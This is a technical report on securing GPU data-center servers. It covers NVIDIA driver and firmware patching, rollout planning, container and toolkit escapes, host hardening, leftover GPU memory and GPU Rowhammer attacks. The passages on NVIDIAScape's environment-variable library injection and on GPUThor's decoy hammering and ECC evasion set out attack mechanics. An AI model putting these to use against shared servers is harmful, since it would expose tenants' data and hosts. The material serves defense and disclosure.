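|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display driver | 0 | 63 | 35 | 98 |
| vGPU software | 1 | 13 | 2 | 16 |
| Both | 1 | 76 | 37 | 114 |

The critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, scores 9.9 and affects the Virtual GPU Manager on Linux, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). The manager runs on the hypervisor side, so operators who divide GPUs among customers need to patch most urgently. An operator who gives each customer whole GPUs may not run the manager, but still has 98 driver flaws to fix.

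Security NEXT reports that some of the driver flaws are in firmware. The fixes come in new driver versions, including 615.71.09 for Linux, so the affected firmware is probably GSP-RM and similar code that ships with the driver. If so, an operator could fix everything in the September bulletin without writing to flash.

Older hardware gets patches for a limited time. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA plans security updates through 2028 for its Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. Volta includes the V100, a data-center GPU from 2017.

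The September bulletin appears to be the latest for data-center drivers as of early December 2026. On November 24, NVIDIA disclosed ten flaws in Jetson Linux and IGX OS, its operating systems for robots and industrial machines, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026). One has a severity score of 9.8, but a GPU data center normally runs neither system.

A list of only drivers and GPU firmware omits other software that a GPU cluster depends on. In August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told operators to update NVOS, the operating system of the switches that connect GPUs in a rack, and Triton, a server program for running models (*NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)*).

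Monitoring tools need patches too. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 8.2, in DCGM Exporter, which publishes each GPU's temperature, load and errors. Researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed this data to the internet without a password. About a quarter also exposed debugging pages, which an attacker could flood with requests until the exporter ran out of memory and crashed. The researchers first blamed careless configuration, but then reproduced the behavior with NVIDIA's unmodified official software. They also found 12,096 servers where Node Exporter, a more general monitoring tool, revealed details such as the firmware versions of network cards. An attacker could use these details to find operators who are behind on updates.

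### The update in order

NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX H100 and H200 covers most of the following sequence. The compatibility check comes from the guide's warnings, and the signature check is part of the PLDM process.

1. Inventory. The operator uses nvfwupd to compare the installed version of each component with the version in the new package.
2. Compatibility. The operator checks whether the installed version can go straight to the new one.
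3. Draining. The operator stops sending jobs to the server and waits for running jobs to finish or save their state.
4. Staging. The BMC receives its own new firmware and restarts. It then passes new images to the other components on the motherboard tray and to those on the GPU tray.
5. Signature check. Each device verifies its image before applying it.
6. Activation. The operator resets the server and, where a component needs it, disconnects the power.
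7. Verification. The operator reads the versions again and, ideally, runs a test job before returning the server to service.

The inventory has to cover missing components as well as outdated ones. According to NVIDIA's documentation, nvfwupd accepts a file listing the components that must be present before an update begins. It also runs pre-flight checks, though operators can skip these with an option.

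Servers that have missed several updates are prone to compatibility problems. On one DGX system, VBIOS versions before 97.00.5E use data structures that are incompatible with those in versions after 97.00.7C. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for that system warns that updating directly between them might fail, so the operator has to install an intermediate version first. On the DGX H100, updating the BMC from either of two early releases straight to version 24.09.17 requires a factory reset.

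Draining has to be complete because any GPU activity can block a VBIOS update. NVIDIA warns that even running nvidia-smi can do so. Many monitoring systems run that command every few seconds, so the operator has to pause them too.

Under the PLDM standard, according to the tutorial *PLDM Firmware Update (Type 5)*, the device requests the image from the BMC piece by piece, verifies its signature, applies it, and then activates it. If the BMC passes on a forged image, the device should therefore return an error. The GPU still needs to check its firmware at boot, because images can reach the flash by another route.

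Activating new firmware may involve physical work in the data center. The DGX H100 procedure requires unplugging all power supplies for five to six minutes, which an operator with hundreds of servers will want to do with remotely switched power units. On the DGX B300, a command to the BMC does this instead. But NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for that model uses a form of the command that also restores the BMC's factory settings, including the user name and password "admin". Until someone sets a new password, anyone who can reach the BMC over the network can log in. A script that updates servers overnight should change the password as its next step, on a network that no tenant can reach.

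### Interrupted and failed updates

Many components keep two copies of their firmware. The update tool writes the new version to one copy, and a later step called "background copy" updates the other. If the write is interrupted, for example by a power failure, the component can in principle start from the intact copy. However, NVIDIA warns that a heavy workload during an update can still leave a component unusable.

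If the operator runs the background copy too early, a faulty new version can replace the only good one, but skipping the copy leaves the old version and its known flaws in the second slot, and the machine may return to it after a fault. For the BMC and the CPU's start-up firmware, NVIDIA's guides put the copy after the operator has restarted the server and confirmed the new versions. Fleet records should include both slots, because a server that looks up to date may still hold vulnerable firmware in the second.

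Some updates fail before the tool writes anything. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* describes a failure that occurs because the server is off. Dell's BMC doesn't list the GPU board in that state, so the update fails its inventory check. An operator who shuts servers down before maintenance as a precaution would get this error on every one.

An update can also appear complete when it isn't. NVIDIA's *About the nvfwupd Tool* explains that nvfwupd, when started in the background, prints a task number and exits, and the operator has to query that number to follow the update. A script that treats the exit as completion would restart the server during the write. Even after the write finishes, the old firmware keeps running until the right kind of reset. For example, the external root of trust stays on its old version if the operator restarts the server without disconnecting the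 power.

An update tool can also report errors when nothing is wrong. On the DGX H100, the tool that updates network cards ends a normal run with a message that it encountered errors, because it can't update one internal device that needs a separate process. The operator has to exempt that device by name, since a script that stopped at any error would reject every healthy server and one that ignored all errors would miss the broken ones.

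An update that installs correctly can also introduce a new fault. *NVIDIA GeForce Hotfix Driver 621.35 Addresses Bug Causing Excessive SSD Writes* reports that two Windows drivers for consumer cards repeatedly rewrote a log file, writing up to 30 GB an hour on some machines. NVIDIA released a fix on November 20, 2026. Signature and version checks would not have caught this fault, but running the drivers on a small group of test machines for a few days might have.

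### Protection against old versions

Owners of those consumer cards could avoid the bug by going back to an earlier driver, but an intruder can do the same to bring back known flaws. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this kind of attack. The device stores a minimum version *m* where software can't lower it, for example in fuses, and accepts an image of version *v* only if its signature is valid and *v* ≥ *m*. After a security fix, the vendor or the operator raises *m*.

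Raising *m* in fuses is permanent, so a device can't return to its old firmware if the new firmware turns out to be faulty. Designers usually reduce this risk by numbering security versions separately from releases. Ten releases may share one security version, and an operator can move freely among them. The security version rises only when a release fixes a serious flaw, and a careful operator waits until that release has run well before raising *m*.

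NVIDIA does not explain in its DGX update guides whether its GPUs enforce a minimum firmware version. Hopper GPUs can revoke firmware, so some mechanism exists, but the rules it follows are not public. The nvfwupd tool also has a "force update" setting, but NVIDIA documents only how to enable, disable or check it. A buyer should ask whether this setting allows older versions to be installed, or test it on a spare server.

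The question applies to both GSP-RM and the firmware in flash. Remote customers can also protect themselves by refusing to release data to a GPU that reports an outdated version.

### What AMD documents

AMD's counterpart to the VBIOS is the Integrated Firmware Image (IFWI). The amdfwflash tool updates this image and the remote-management firmware on five Instinct platforms from the MI50 to the MI350 (AMD, 2026). AMD also bundles firmware for its GPU servers. The notes for one bundle list the current and previous versions of the root of trust and the IFWI, which makes an inventory easier to check (AMD, 2025).

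AMD's firmware and software updates can also depend on one another, so operators can't always plan them separately. For example, a 2024 firmware bundle for the MI300X required version 6.2.2 of ROCm, AMD's programming platform, according to AMD (2024).

Another set of AMD bundle notes lists the fields SecurityVersion and SigningKeyID, both set to 0. A device would need fields like these to reject old firmware and to replace a stolen signing key. Their names don't prove that the hardware enforces either protection, and a SecurityVersion of 0 suggests that AMD had not yet raised the minimum version for that component.

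### How long a fleet stays exposed

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and NVIDIA publishes a bulletin today. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Updating the firmware takes 2 hours per server, which is NVIDIA's estimate for the DGX H100 (90 minutes for the two trays and 30 for the network cards).
- Draining the server, installing the driver and testing take another 2 hours.
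- At most 2% of the servers, or 20, may be out of service at once.
- The operator spends 5 days trying the new versions on spare machines first.
- No update fails.

The operator needs 50 batches of 20 servers. At 4 hours each, the batches take 200 hours, or 8.3 days of round-the-clock work. The last server is safe 13.3 days after the bulletin, and the average server is safe after a little over 9 days.

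If each server is out of service for *w* hours and at most a fraction *c* of the fleet can be out at once, the rollout takes *w*/*c* hours. With *w* = 4 and *c* = 0.02, that is 200 hours. The time doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, provided that the operator can automate the work.

| Plan | Hours out per server | Servers out at once | Length of rollout | Last server patched after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
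| Driver only | 2 | 20 | 4.2 days | 9.2 days |
| Driver and firmware | 4 | 20 | 8.3 days | 13.3 days |
| Driver and firmware, 5% cap | 4 | 50 | 3.3 days | 8.3 days |
| Driver and firmware, 8 hours a night | 4 | 20 | 25 days | 30 days |

Each of the three plans that include firmware takes 32,000 GPU-hours. A higher cap shortens the exposure without adding to that total, but takes more servers offline at once. Working only at night, as many companies do by habit, makes the rollout take three times as long.

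Peter Haigh advises patching within hours, and all of these plans take far longer. To finish the full rollout in one day, the operator would have to take 167 servers out of service at a time and skip the five days of testing. To install only the driver in one day, the operator would have to take out 84 at a time. The fixes for the September bulletin came in the driver, so it made sense to install the driver first and flash the firmware later, during ordinary maintenance.

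The order in which the operator updates servers also matters. If 200 of the 1,000 servers run code from outside customers, the operator can install the new driver on those in the first 20 hours. The other 800 stay exposed for longer, but fewer people can attack them.

If 1% of the servers break during the update and wait for parts, those ten servers take up half of the 20 places, and the rest of the rollout runs at half speed. Stopping the rollout after two failures in the same batch would limit the damage from a bad release.

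The cap makes sense only for servers that work independently, as those answering users' requests often do. A single training run may span hundreds of servers and stop when any of them goes offline. The operator would do better to save the run's state, update all its servers together in about four hours, and then resume the run.

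## Hardening the driver, the operating system and containers

A fully patched driver can still contain unreported flaws, so operators also limit which programs can reach it and how much an attacker gains by compromising it.

### One memory request

Suppose a CUDA program asks for 1 GB of GPU memory.

1. The program calls the CUDA user-mode driver. This library runs inside the same process, so the program could alter it or bypass it.
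2. The library opens a device file, such as /dev/nvidia0, and sends a command through it to the kernel-mode driver. The request has now entered the kernel.
3. The kernel-mode driver checks the request and finds free memory. It passes some management work to the GSP firmware as messages.
4. The driver writes the page-table entries. It normally uses 2 MB pages, according to Lin and colleagues, so 1 GB takes 512 of them.
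5. When the program's GPU code uses the new memory, the GPU's memory-management unit looks up each address in those tables.
6. If an entry points to the server's main memory, the access leaves the GPU over PCIe and the IOMMU checks it.

The request crosses up to four boundaries:

| Boundary | What enforces it | What a flaw can give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Program to kernel | Checks in the kernel-mode driver | The host's kernel |
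| Kernel to GPU firmware | Checks at both ends of the message channel | The GPU, or the kernel if the attack starts on the GPU |
| One program's GPU memory to another's | The memory-management unit, using the driver's page tables | Other programs' data |
| GPU to main memory | The IOMMU | Main memory that the GPU should not reach |

Each page-table entry includes two bits that mark the address as GPU memory or main memory. Anyone who can write the entries can therefore point the GPU at main memory, where only the IOMMU limits what it can access. The driver also controls how the GPU switches between programs.

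### How a driver flaw gives away the host

Linux does not isolate drivers from the rest of the kernel, so an attacker who takes over the GPU driver can change any process, file permission or security setting on the machine.

The French security company Quarkslab demonstrated this with two flaws in NVIDIA's open kernel modules, using an unprivileged program. The first flaw appeared when the program tried to map a type of memory that belongs to no GPU. The driver followed a null pointer and crashed. Linux killed the program but kept running.

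The second flaw let Quarkslab use the crash to read and write kernel memory. The driver keeps a list of operations in progress, and it stored each entry on the stack (temporary working memory) of the program's kernel thread. After the crash, Linux released the stack, but the list still pointed to it. Quarkslab filled the released memory with carefully arranged data, which the driver treated as a genuine entry.

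Quarkslab ran the attack on a laptop using the server edition of the driver. The attack depended on precise timing and used the laptop's webcam to obtain suitable blocks of memory. Few GPU servers have a webcam, so an attacker would need another way to obtain those blocks. NVIDIA fixed both flaws in October 2025, but Quarkslab noticed that it had introduced the safer way of storing entries in only one function. Quarkslab suspected, without testing it, that another crash could expose the same weakness elsewhere.

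Linux can halt the machine after a crash inside the kernel, which would have stopped this attack at its first step. But then any user who finds a way to crash the driver can shut down the server. That is probably a good trade on a host that holds valuable weights, but a worse one on a host where hundreds of customers expect uninterrupted service.

### Moving driver work into firmware

On GPUs with a GSP, much of the code that handles the hardware's internal details runs on the GPU instead of in the host's kernel. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes the firmware as a layer that hides those details from the driver, so the driver can be simpler. A mistake in the moved code no longer corrupts the kernel directly.

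The drawback is that more of the privileged code is closed. Outsiders can read the source of NVIDIA's kernel modules and find flaws in it, as Quarkslab did, but they can get GSP-RM only in compiled form. Operators therefore depend on NVIDIA to find flaws in GSP-RM, or on researchers willing to analyze it without the source.

The driver and the firmware exchange messages through shared memory, and each has to check what it receives. As at boot, a compromised driver could send the firmware a false address or size. A compromised GPU could send the driver a message with a stated length greater than its real length, so that the driver reads past the end. Lin and colleagues similarly got from the GPU into the host's kernel by corrupting data that the driver accepted without enough checking. The IOMMU did not prevent this because the driver had deliberately given the GPU access to that memory.

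Developers still find mistakes in this channel. Radix Linux's copy of the kernel source lists a December 2025 correction to how the Nova driver calculates the length of messages from the GSP. Linux 7.1 added more fixes and hardening to the queue that carries commands to the GSP, according to Root.cz's *Linuxové jádro 7.1*.

Shutting down the driver is also risky, because if the GSP keeps running, its firmware could write to main memory that the kernel has since given to another program. Courbot, in *[PATCH v7 0/4] gpu*, proposed changes that make the Nova driver leave the GPU in a clean state when it detaches.

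### NVIDIA's open modules and Nova

NVIDIA released open-source kernel modules in 2022, mainly for data-center GPUs. According to Tweakers' *Nvidia gaat standaard de opensourceversie van zijn Linux-gpu-drivers installeren*, the installer has chosen them by default since driver release R560 in 2024 if every GPU in the machine supports them. Gerke's *Mehr Leistung und weniger Einschränkungen* notes that the open modules need a GSP, and therefore a GPU from the Turing generation or later. The older V100 still needs NVIDIA's closed modules. The CUDA user-mode driver and the GSP firmware remain closed.

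The nova-core driver is part of Nova, a separate project that engineers from NVIDIA, Red Hat and elsewhere are writing in Rust within the official Linux source. Other parts of Nova build on nova-core, including a graphics driver and support for virtual GPUs.

Nova is eventually meant to replace NVIDIA's own open modules, according to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*, which covers an October 2026 conference talk by two of the developers. At the time of the talk, Nova could start the GSP firmware on GPUs from Turing to Blackwell but didn't yet support CUDA, so operators who run CUDA jobs can't switch yet. It also doesn't offer the same interfaces as the existing driver, so NVIDIA's user-mode software will have to change. Part of the virtual-GPU support is due in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6, according to Maldonado's *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova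 y el kernel lo verá por* (2026).

Rust is a memory-safe language. Its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it or leave a pointer to a stack that no longer exists, and it requires programmers to handle the case in which a value is missing. The compiled program stops if it tries to read past the end of an array. Ordinary Rust code would have been very unlikely to contain either of the flaws that Quarkslab combined.

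But a driver can't be written entirely in ordinary Rust. To control hardware and share memory with a GPU, it needs sections that the programmer marks as "unsafe", where the compiler can't verify everything. zx2c4, another host of the kernel's source, lists two Nova fixes from March 2026 that illustrate this limit. One corrected invalid pointer handling in the code that accesses memory shared with the GSP, and the other fixed a stack overflow that occurred when Nova allocated such memory.

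Krummrich and Hubbard (2026) explain in *Nova* that Rust's type system helps enforce the boundaries between the driver's parts at compile time. That prevents many programming mistakes, but all the parts still run in the same kernel with the same privileges. Rust also doesn't fix the closed firmware or a bad rule about who may use which GPU, even if the driver carries out that rule correctly.

### Containers share the host's kernel

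Many operators put each customer's or team's software in a container, which is a group of ordinary processes. The host's kernel gives these processes their own view of files, users and networks and limits their memory and processor time. When a program in the container opens a file or asks for GPU memory, it calls the same kernel as every other program on the host. Any kernel flaw it can reach may therefore give it control of the host and all the other containers.

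Such flaws have become easy to find. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026, and a warning that major Linux distributions are slow to pass on the fixes. It also describes a vulnerability that an AI system from the security company XBOW found in code originally meant for IBM mainframes. Few people had reviewed that code because it could not run on ordinary servers until a recent kernel change.

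In November 2026, LWN's *NGINX2Root* described a flaw in SCTP, a networking protocol that few GPU servers need. Researchers combined this flaw with one in the web server nginx to escape a Docker container and gain root on the host. Many distributions load the SCTP module automatically when a program first tries to use it. No kernel fix existed at the time, so the researchers advised operators to block the module.

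### Escapes through the container toolkit

GPU support gives an attacker one more way to escape a container. To use the GPU, a container needs the GPU's device files and a user-mode driver that matches the version of the host's kernel driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs with root privileges on the host to supply both while the container starts.

In May 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz reported a flaw in this step, CVE-2025-23266. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit ran a helper program that inherited environment variables from the container's image. Environment variables are named settings that a program reads when it starts, and one of them tells Linux to load an extra library into the program. With only three lines of build instructions, an attacker could create an image that set this variable and included a malicious library. The helper would then load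 the library and run it as root on the host.

The attack worked if a person or an automatic service started the attacker's image on a server with a vulnerable toolkit. The attacker didn't need an account on the host or a connection to it from the internet. Cloud services that let customers bring their own images routinely start them.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA published a fix in toolkit version 1.17.8 on July 15, 2025, 59 days after the report. Operators who couldn't update immediately could turn off the helper. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, the NVIDIA software that installs the toolkit across a cluster, as affected, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists it as fixed. Version 25.3.1 is probably fixed, because Wiz's own instructions for a temporary fix apply only to earlier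 versions. Checking the toolkit version on a server shows whether it has the fix.

The toolkit had a serious flaw before this one and another after it. The earlier flaw, CVE-2024-0132, affected versions up to 1.16.1 and could let a crafted image reach the host's files, according to the vulnerability database AVID. The later one, CVE-2026-24260, became public on July 1, 2026, and affected versions up to 1.19.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives it a score of 8.5 and lists no workaround, so operators have to install version 1.19.1. Amazon released its fixed package on July 20, according to Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026).

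Both are time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, in which software checks something and an attacker swaps it before the software uses it. The FSP avoids this at boot by copying firmware before verifying it. This is harder for container tools, because they work with files that a container can change while the tools are using them.

Avoiding NVIDIA's toolkit wouldn't remove the risk. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three flaws in runC, the program that Docker and many other tools use to start containers, with or without a GPU. In two of them, an attacker swaps a file that runC expects for a link to a different file.

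### Putting a virtual machine around the container

Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between customers and recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtualization. A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, has its own small kernel and only a few simulated devices. It starts much faster than a conventional virtual machine. The open-source project Kata Containers runs containers inside microVMs while letting operators keep their usual container tools.

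GPU passthrough assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the NVIDIA driver runs inside that machine. A customer who exploits a flaw in the driver or the toolkit therefore takes over only their own virtual machine. To reach the host, they would also have to break the hypervisor, the IOMMU or the GPU's own protections. Hypervisors have flaws too, but a small hypervisor has far less code for an attacker to search than the Linux kernel and the GPU driver combined.

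One drawback of passthrough is that each customer occupies at least one whole GPU, even if they need only a tenth of it. Sharing a GPU between virtual machines brings back some of the risks that passthrough avoids. Not every microVM product supports GPU passthrough. The driver also becomes part of the customer's system, so customers can still be running an outdated version after the operator has patched every host.

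A customer who controls the whole GPU can also change settings that survive a restart, possibly including error correction. Before assigning the GPU to anyone else, the operator should reset it and compare its settings with a known list.

For a company that runs only its own code, ordinary containers on a patched host may be enough. An operator that accepts code from strangers should use virtual machines, because the toolkit alone has had three serious flaws in about two years.

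### Hardening the host

The GPU's boot sequence doesn't check the kernel-mode driver, so the host has to. With secure boot on, the server's start-up firmware verifies the boot loader, which verifies the kernel. The operator can then set the kernel to load only signed modules, which stops an intruder who gains root from simply loading an altered GPU driver.

Many Linux systems compile NVIDIA's kernel modules on each server and sign them there, which leaves the private signing key on the same machine. An intruder with root can use that key to sign anything. It is safer to compile the modules once, sign them on a separate machine and distribute the result. The operator should also turn on the kernel's lockdown mode, which blocks several other ways for root to alter a running kernel.

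The IOMMU should be on and should restrict the GPU's access to memory. Linux has an IOMMU setting called passthrough, which is different from passing a GPU through to a virtual machine. It lets devices that the host uses reach nearly all of main memory, and some operators choose it for speed. An inventory that records only "IOMMU enabled" would not show whether this setting is in use.

Access to the GPU's device files determines who can send commands to the driver. Each container should receive only the files for the GPUs it uses, and accounts that don't run GPU jobs should receive none. Two of the flaws that NVIDIA fixed in May 2026 let ordinary users crash a system through the driver's memory-sharing component, according to TechRadar. File permissions help only if the driver enforces them. Launchpad's *CVE 2021-1056* records that NVIDIA's Linux driver once didn't fully enforce them, which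 weakened the separation between GPUs on the same machine.

The same reasoning applies to devices and kernel features unrelated to GPUs. Quarkslab's attack required a webcam and the nginx attack required SCTP, and a GPU server can run without either.

Debugging interfaces show how a system works and often accept requests without a password. Help Net Security notes that attacks on DCGM Exporter's debugging pages could also slow AI jobs on the same host and would hide the GPUs' condition from the operator. The cloud provider Voltage Park confirmed that customers had set up all the exposed copies of the exporter on its network. Providers therefore need to block the ports these interfaces use at the network's edge, as well as configure their own software correctly.

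Containers should run with as few privileges as possible. Linux divides root's powers into separate capabilities, and a container in "privileged" mode receives all of them. The flaw that XBOW found requires the capability to administer the host's network, which most AI jobs don't need. Operators often grant full privileges because a program fails without them and they don't have time to find out which capability it lacks. Finding out usually takes an afternoon, and the answer applies to every later copy of that container.

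### Leftover data

A GPU job may be able to read what the previous job left in the GPU's memory. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed such a flaw, which they named LeftoverLocals. It concerned local memory, a small, fast workspace inside the GPU's processing units. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear it between programs.

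The researchers ran a chatbot under one account and a program that repeatedly read the GPU's local memory under another. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the second program recovered about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a piece of the chatbot's code. That added up to about 181 MB per answer from a seven-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the text closely. The attacker only needed to run code on the same GPU.

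Vendors fixed the flaw unevenly. Apple corrected it in its A17 and M3 chips, but some older devices, including a MacBook Air with the M2 chip, were still vulnerable when the flaw was disclosed. Qualcomm and Imagination released software updates for some products. AMD planned a mode that clears local memory and stops programs from running side by side, but an administrator has to turn it on. NVIDIA said its GPUs were not affected.

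That answer covers only local memory. Most of a job's data is in the GPU's much larger main memory, and CUDA's standard allocation function is not guaranteed to clear the memory it allocates. After each customer, an operator should end every process on the GPU and reset it. The operator can also test whether this clears the memory by filling it with a recognizable pattern from one account and searching for that pattern from another. The test is worth repeating after each driver update.

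### What a malicious operator can still do

All of these measures rely on software or settings that the operator controls. An operator who wants to copy a customer's weights can add their own signing key to the server's secure boot and load an altered driver. An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the customer, but the host's hypervisor can still read the virtual machine's memory. Clearing memory after a job doesn't help if the operator copied it while the job was running.

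The customer may not notice if the driver has been replaced. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* describes nvdriver, a replacement for NVIDIA's main kernel module. Eric Hartford developed it with AI-assisted reverse engineering to remove restrictions that NVIDIA places on some GPUs. According to the project, existing CUDA programs and the machine-learning library PyTorch run on it without modification. It is still experimental, and Gerke reports that it has crashed on some cards.

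A dishonest operator would have far less work, since they could modify NVIDIA's published source code and leave the version number unchanged. A customer who queried the server for its driver version would see the number they expected.

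## Deciding whether tenants may share a GPU

One customer often can't keep a large GPU busy, so an operator can earn more by letting several share it. The software that keeps those customers apart relies on GPU memory still holding whatever the driver last wrote there. Rowhammer attacks can change that data on some GPUs, so the safety of sharing depends on the type of memory as well as the method of sharing.

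### Four ways to share

With time-slicing, programs take turns on the GPU. The waiting programs' data stays in GPU memory, where only the page tables protect it from the program that is running.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on a GPU at the same time. GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues' study of attacks on GPU page tables, notes that containers from different users can share a GPU this way. Each program has its own page tables, but a serious fault in one program can stop the others.

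Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself. An A100 or H100 can run up to seven instances, each with its own computing units and its own part of the cache and memory. But Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that the instances still share a cache of address translations, which two cooperating programs could use to communicate.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU (vGPU) manager, which runs on the hypervisor side, divides a GPU among virtual machines by either time-slicing or MIG. Customers who rent a vGPU should ask which method their provider uses.

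| Mode | What separates the tenants' GPU memory | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Page tables | The whole GPU, in turns, and one driver |
| MPS | Page tables | Computing units, caches, memory chips and one driver |
| MIG | Hardware partitions and page tables | Some translation hardware, the GPU's firmware and its PCIe link |
| vGPU | Page tables, plus hardware partitions if MIG is on | The hypervisor's GPU manager and the GPU's firmware |

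### How hammering one row changes another

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. To read anything in a row, the chip has to activate the whole row. The charge leaks, so the chip also has to refresh every row regularly. In GDDR6, which many workstation GPUs use, it does so every 32 milliseconds.

Activating a DRAM row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program activates one row thousands of times between refreshes, bits in the neighboring rows can flip. Page tables can't prevent this, because the program reads only memory that belongs to it.

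Memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR). The chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbors early. But it can track only a few rows at once, apparently 16 in these GPUs. Attackers activate decoy rows to fill the tracker, so it misses the row they are hammering.

Decoys take up time the attacker could spend activating the real target. The GPU sends a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds, so a 32-millisecond window contains about 16,800 intervals. The first GPU attack activated its real target once per interval, or about 16,800 times per window. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUThor* that the weakest bits on four GPUs needed between 12,300 and 15,800 activations to flip. The first attack only slightly exceeded that range, which helps to explain why it flipped so few bits.

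### One, two and three flipped bits

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit and detects two. In an eight-bit code of this kind, with four data bits and four check bits, three flipped bits look the same as a single flip elsewhere, so the decoder flips a fourth bit and returns wrong data as if it had been corrected.

The data bits are at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits are at 1, 2, 4 and 8. Two rules fix the check bits:

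- Take the positions from 1 to 7 that hold a 1, write each as a sum of 4, 2 and 1, and cancel every pair of equal numbers. Nothing may remain.
- The total number of 1s must be even.

Suppose all the data bits are 0, so all eight stored bits are 0. Position 5 is 4+1, position 6 is 4+2, and position 7 is 4+2+1.

| Flipped positions | What remains | Number of 1s | What the ECC circuit does | Wrong bits afterward |
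|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4+1 = 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 back | None |
| 5 and 6 | 1+2 = 3 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | Two |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 4 | Odd | Flips bit 4 and reports a correction | Four |

Three flips produce the same result as a single flip at position 4. The circuit therefore flips a correct bit, and the program continues with wrong data.

NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code it uses, but Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they caused that each byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data. If so, an attacker would need three bit flips within the same 16 bytes to avoid detection.

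### From eight flips to control of the host

In 2025, a University of Toronto group became the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete GPU (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, *GPUHammer*). Their attack ran ordinary CUDA code on an RTX A6000 that the attacker and the victim shared by time-slicing. It produced up to eight flips across four banks, which are separate blocks of rows in the memory chips. A single flip in a model's weights cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, because a flip in a number's exponent can make a weight thousands of times larger.

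The same group's GPUBreach attack targeted page tables instead. The driver keeps these in 2 MB regions. The first region is too far from any program's data to be hammered, but when it fills, the driver puts the next one among ordinary data. Filling a region with entries for normal 2 MB pages would take about 256 GB of memory, more than the GPU has, so Lin and colleagues got the driver to create smaller pages and needed only 1 GB.

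A bit flip in one entry then pointed that entry to another page table, which the attacker could rewrite at will. The researchers read secret keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC cryptography library and copied a language model's weights. With ECC off, they could also take over the host despite the IOMMU. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to the large cloud companies, and Google paid them a $600 reward.

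GeForge and GDDRHammer, from two other groups, reached the host more directly by pointing page-table entries at main memory. This worked only with the IOMMU off. GeForge ran on both workstation and consumer GPUs, according to the abstract in Tux Machines' *Graphics* (2026). Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the demonstration on an RTX 3060 ended with a root shell.

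Researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech developed GDDRHammer, which hammers the rows on both sides of its target. Turning on ECC stopped every GPU Rowhammer attack known when Sims wrote *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, so the article's claim that ECC can only slow such attacks was premature for GPUs.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Host takeover shown |
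|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Yes, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Yes, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes, even with ECC and the IOMMU on |

### GPUThor

The Toronto group published GPUThor in August 2026. Earlier GPU attacks had activated the target's neighbor about as often as each decoy. Attacks on CPU memory had long activated the neighbor much more often, but GPUs merge repeated requests for the same row, so the extra requests had no effect. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU doesn't merge requests that come from different thread groups and access different parts of the row.

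They also found that TRR acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not at every interval as earlier work had assumed. The attack could therefore hammer hard for five intervals and use the sixth only for decoys. This gave about 110,000 activations per 32-millisecond window, 6.6 times as many as GPUHammer.

The researchers tested four GPUs with ECC off, hammering four banks on each for 24 hours per bank:

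| GPU | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB | Time to take over the host with GPUHammer | Time with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,000 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,000 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

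The paper's headline figure of 500 to 23,500 times more bit flips compares the A5000, the most vulnerable of the four GPUs, with earlier results from an A6000. On the same GPU, the increase over GPUHammer was 143 to 2,602 times.

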